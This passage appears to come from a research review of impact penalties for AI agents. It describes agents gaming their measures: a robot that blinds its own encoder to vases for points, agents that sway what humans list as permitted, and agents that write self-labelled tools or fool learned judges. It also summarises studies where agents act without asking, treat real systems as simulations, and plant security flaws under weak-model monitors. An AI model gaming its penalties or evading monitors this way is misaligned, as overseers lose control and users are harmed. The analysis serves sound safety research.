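A frozen encoder works only while the world resembles its training data, so a designer may want to retrain it periodically. If the new data come from the agent's own camera, the agent's behavior affects which variables the encoder learns. A robot that has broken every vase in the house will collect no more pictures of whole vases. An encoder trained on its recent pictures may then fail to tell a new vase from a heap of shards, although the robot never aimed for this.

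Training could also reward the agent for making its encoder ignore vases. Suppose the robot can keep vases out of its training pictures by turning its camera away, and loses 1 point per trip for 20 trips by doing so. After retraining, the encoder no longer registers vases, and the robot saves 1 point per trip by taking the straight path. If its score also counts the next 100 trips, it gains 100 − 20 = 80 points. This incentive disappears if each training step counts only penalties from the current encoder, but the encoder could still stop registering vases by accident.

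An agent's categories can also come from people. Arbital considers an agent whose programmers keep a list of permitted consequences. For example, curing cancer is allowed to cause people to notice that they feel better. Such an agent has a reason to influence what goes on the list, or to seek effects that the programmers are likely to permit by mistake. Arbital adds that any measure based on the causes of an agent's observations is vulnerable to someone who tampers with those causes.

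Software agents already rely on labels of this kind. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, which lets a tool's provider label it "read-only" or "destructive". These labels are only advisory. If a penalty counted only calls to tools labeled "destructive", it would miss damage done by mislabeled tools, and an agent that could write its own tools might be able to choose their labels.

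### Language-model agents

The recent studies of side effects in language-model agents described here show where designers currently get their variables, but none tests a gerrymandered variable or trains an agent's variables together with an impact penalty.

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where people list the permitted changes by hand, the most common failures involve descriptions that fit more than one thing. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice sent two emails with that subject. The models were instructed to ask if a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of such runs.

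Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents using a fixed program that checks each action against written rules and subtracts points for violations, such as running a destructive command. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. Agents trained with and without it solved about the same share of tasks, only around a tenth. An agent trained on the penalty alone learned to do nothing useful. Li and Shi advise against replacing the written rules with a learned judge, because the agent may learn to fool it. That advice would also apply to a learned measure of impact. Their rules came from people who knew the tasks, and they leave open how to find such rules automatically.

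In related tests on a simpler set of file tasks, the agent learned almost as efficiently when three general rules replaced the written ones. The general rules were based on whether a tool observes, changes or verifies something, or ends the task. Designers may therefore be able to avoid writing rules for every task, but only if the tools are categorized correctly.

An agent can also put a whole system in the wrong category. Suppose a penalty ignores changes inside simulations, and an agent in a security test mistakes a real company's computers for simulated ones. It could then break into them without penalty.

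*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* comes closest to a learned impact penalty. For each of 300 real software bugs, an agent wrote three patches of increasing thoroughness. Half the time, the experimenters secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model scored each patch. A patch's penalty was the total difference between its scores and those of the least thorough patch, the baseline. Without a penalty, the system always chose the most thorough patch. It fixed 29.0% of the bugs and accepted a planted flaw in 55.0% of cases. With the penalty adjusted to allow flaws in 5% of cases, it met that target exactly but fixed only 14.3% of the bugs, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the baseline.

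The method's statistical guarantee assumes that every action other than the baseline changes at least one score. If B is the largest advantage that any action has over the baseline, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, then a penalty weight of B/κ is enough to prevent harm. With B at 1 and κ at 0.5, that weight is 2. If the models can barely distinguish a flawed patch from the baseline and κ is 0.01, this weight rises to 100, which may also rule out many useful patches. If the models give the flawed patch and the baseline identical scores, the guarantee no longer holds.
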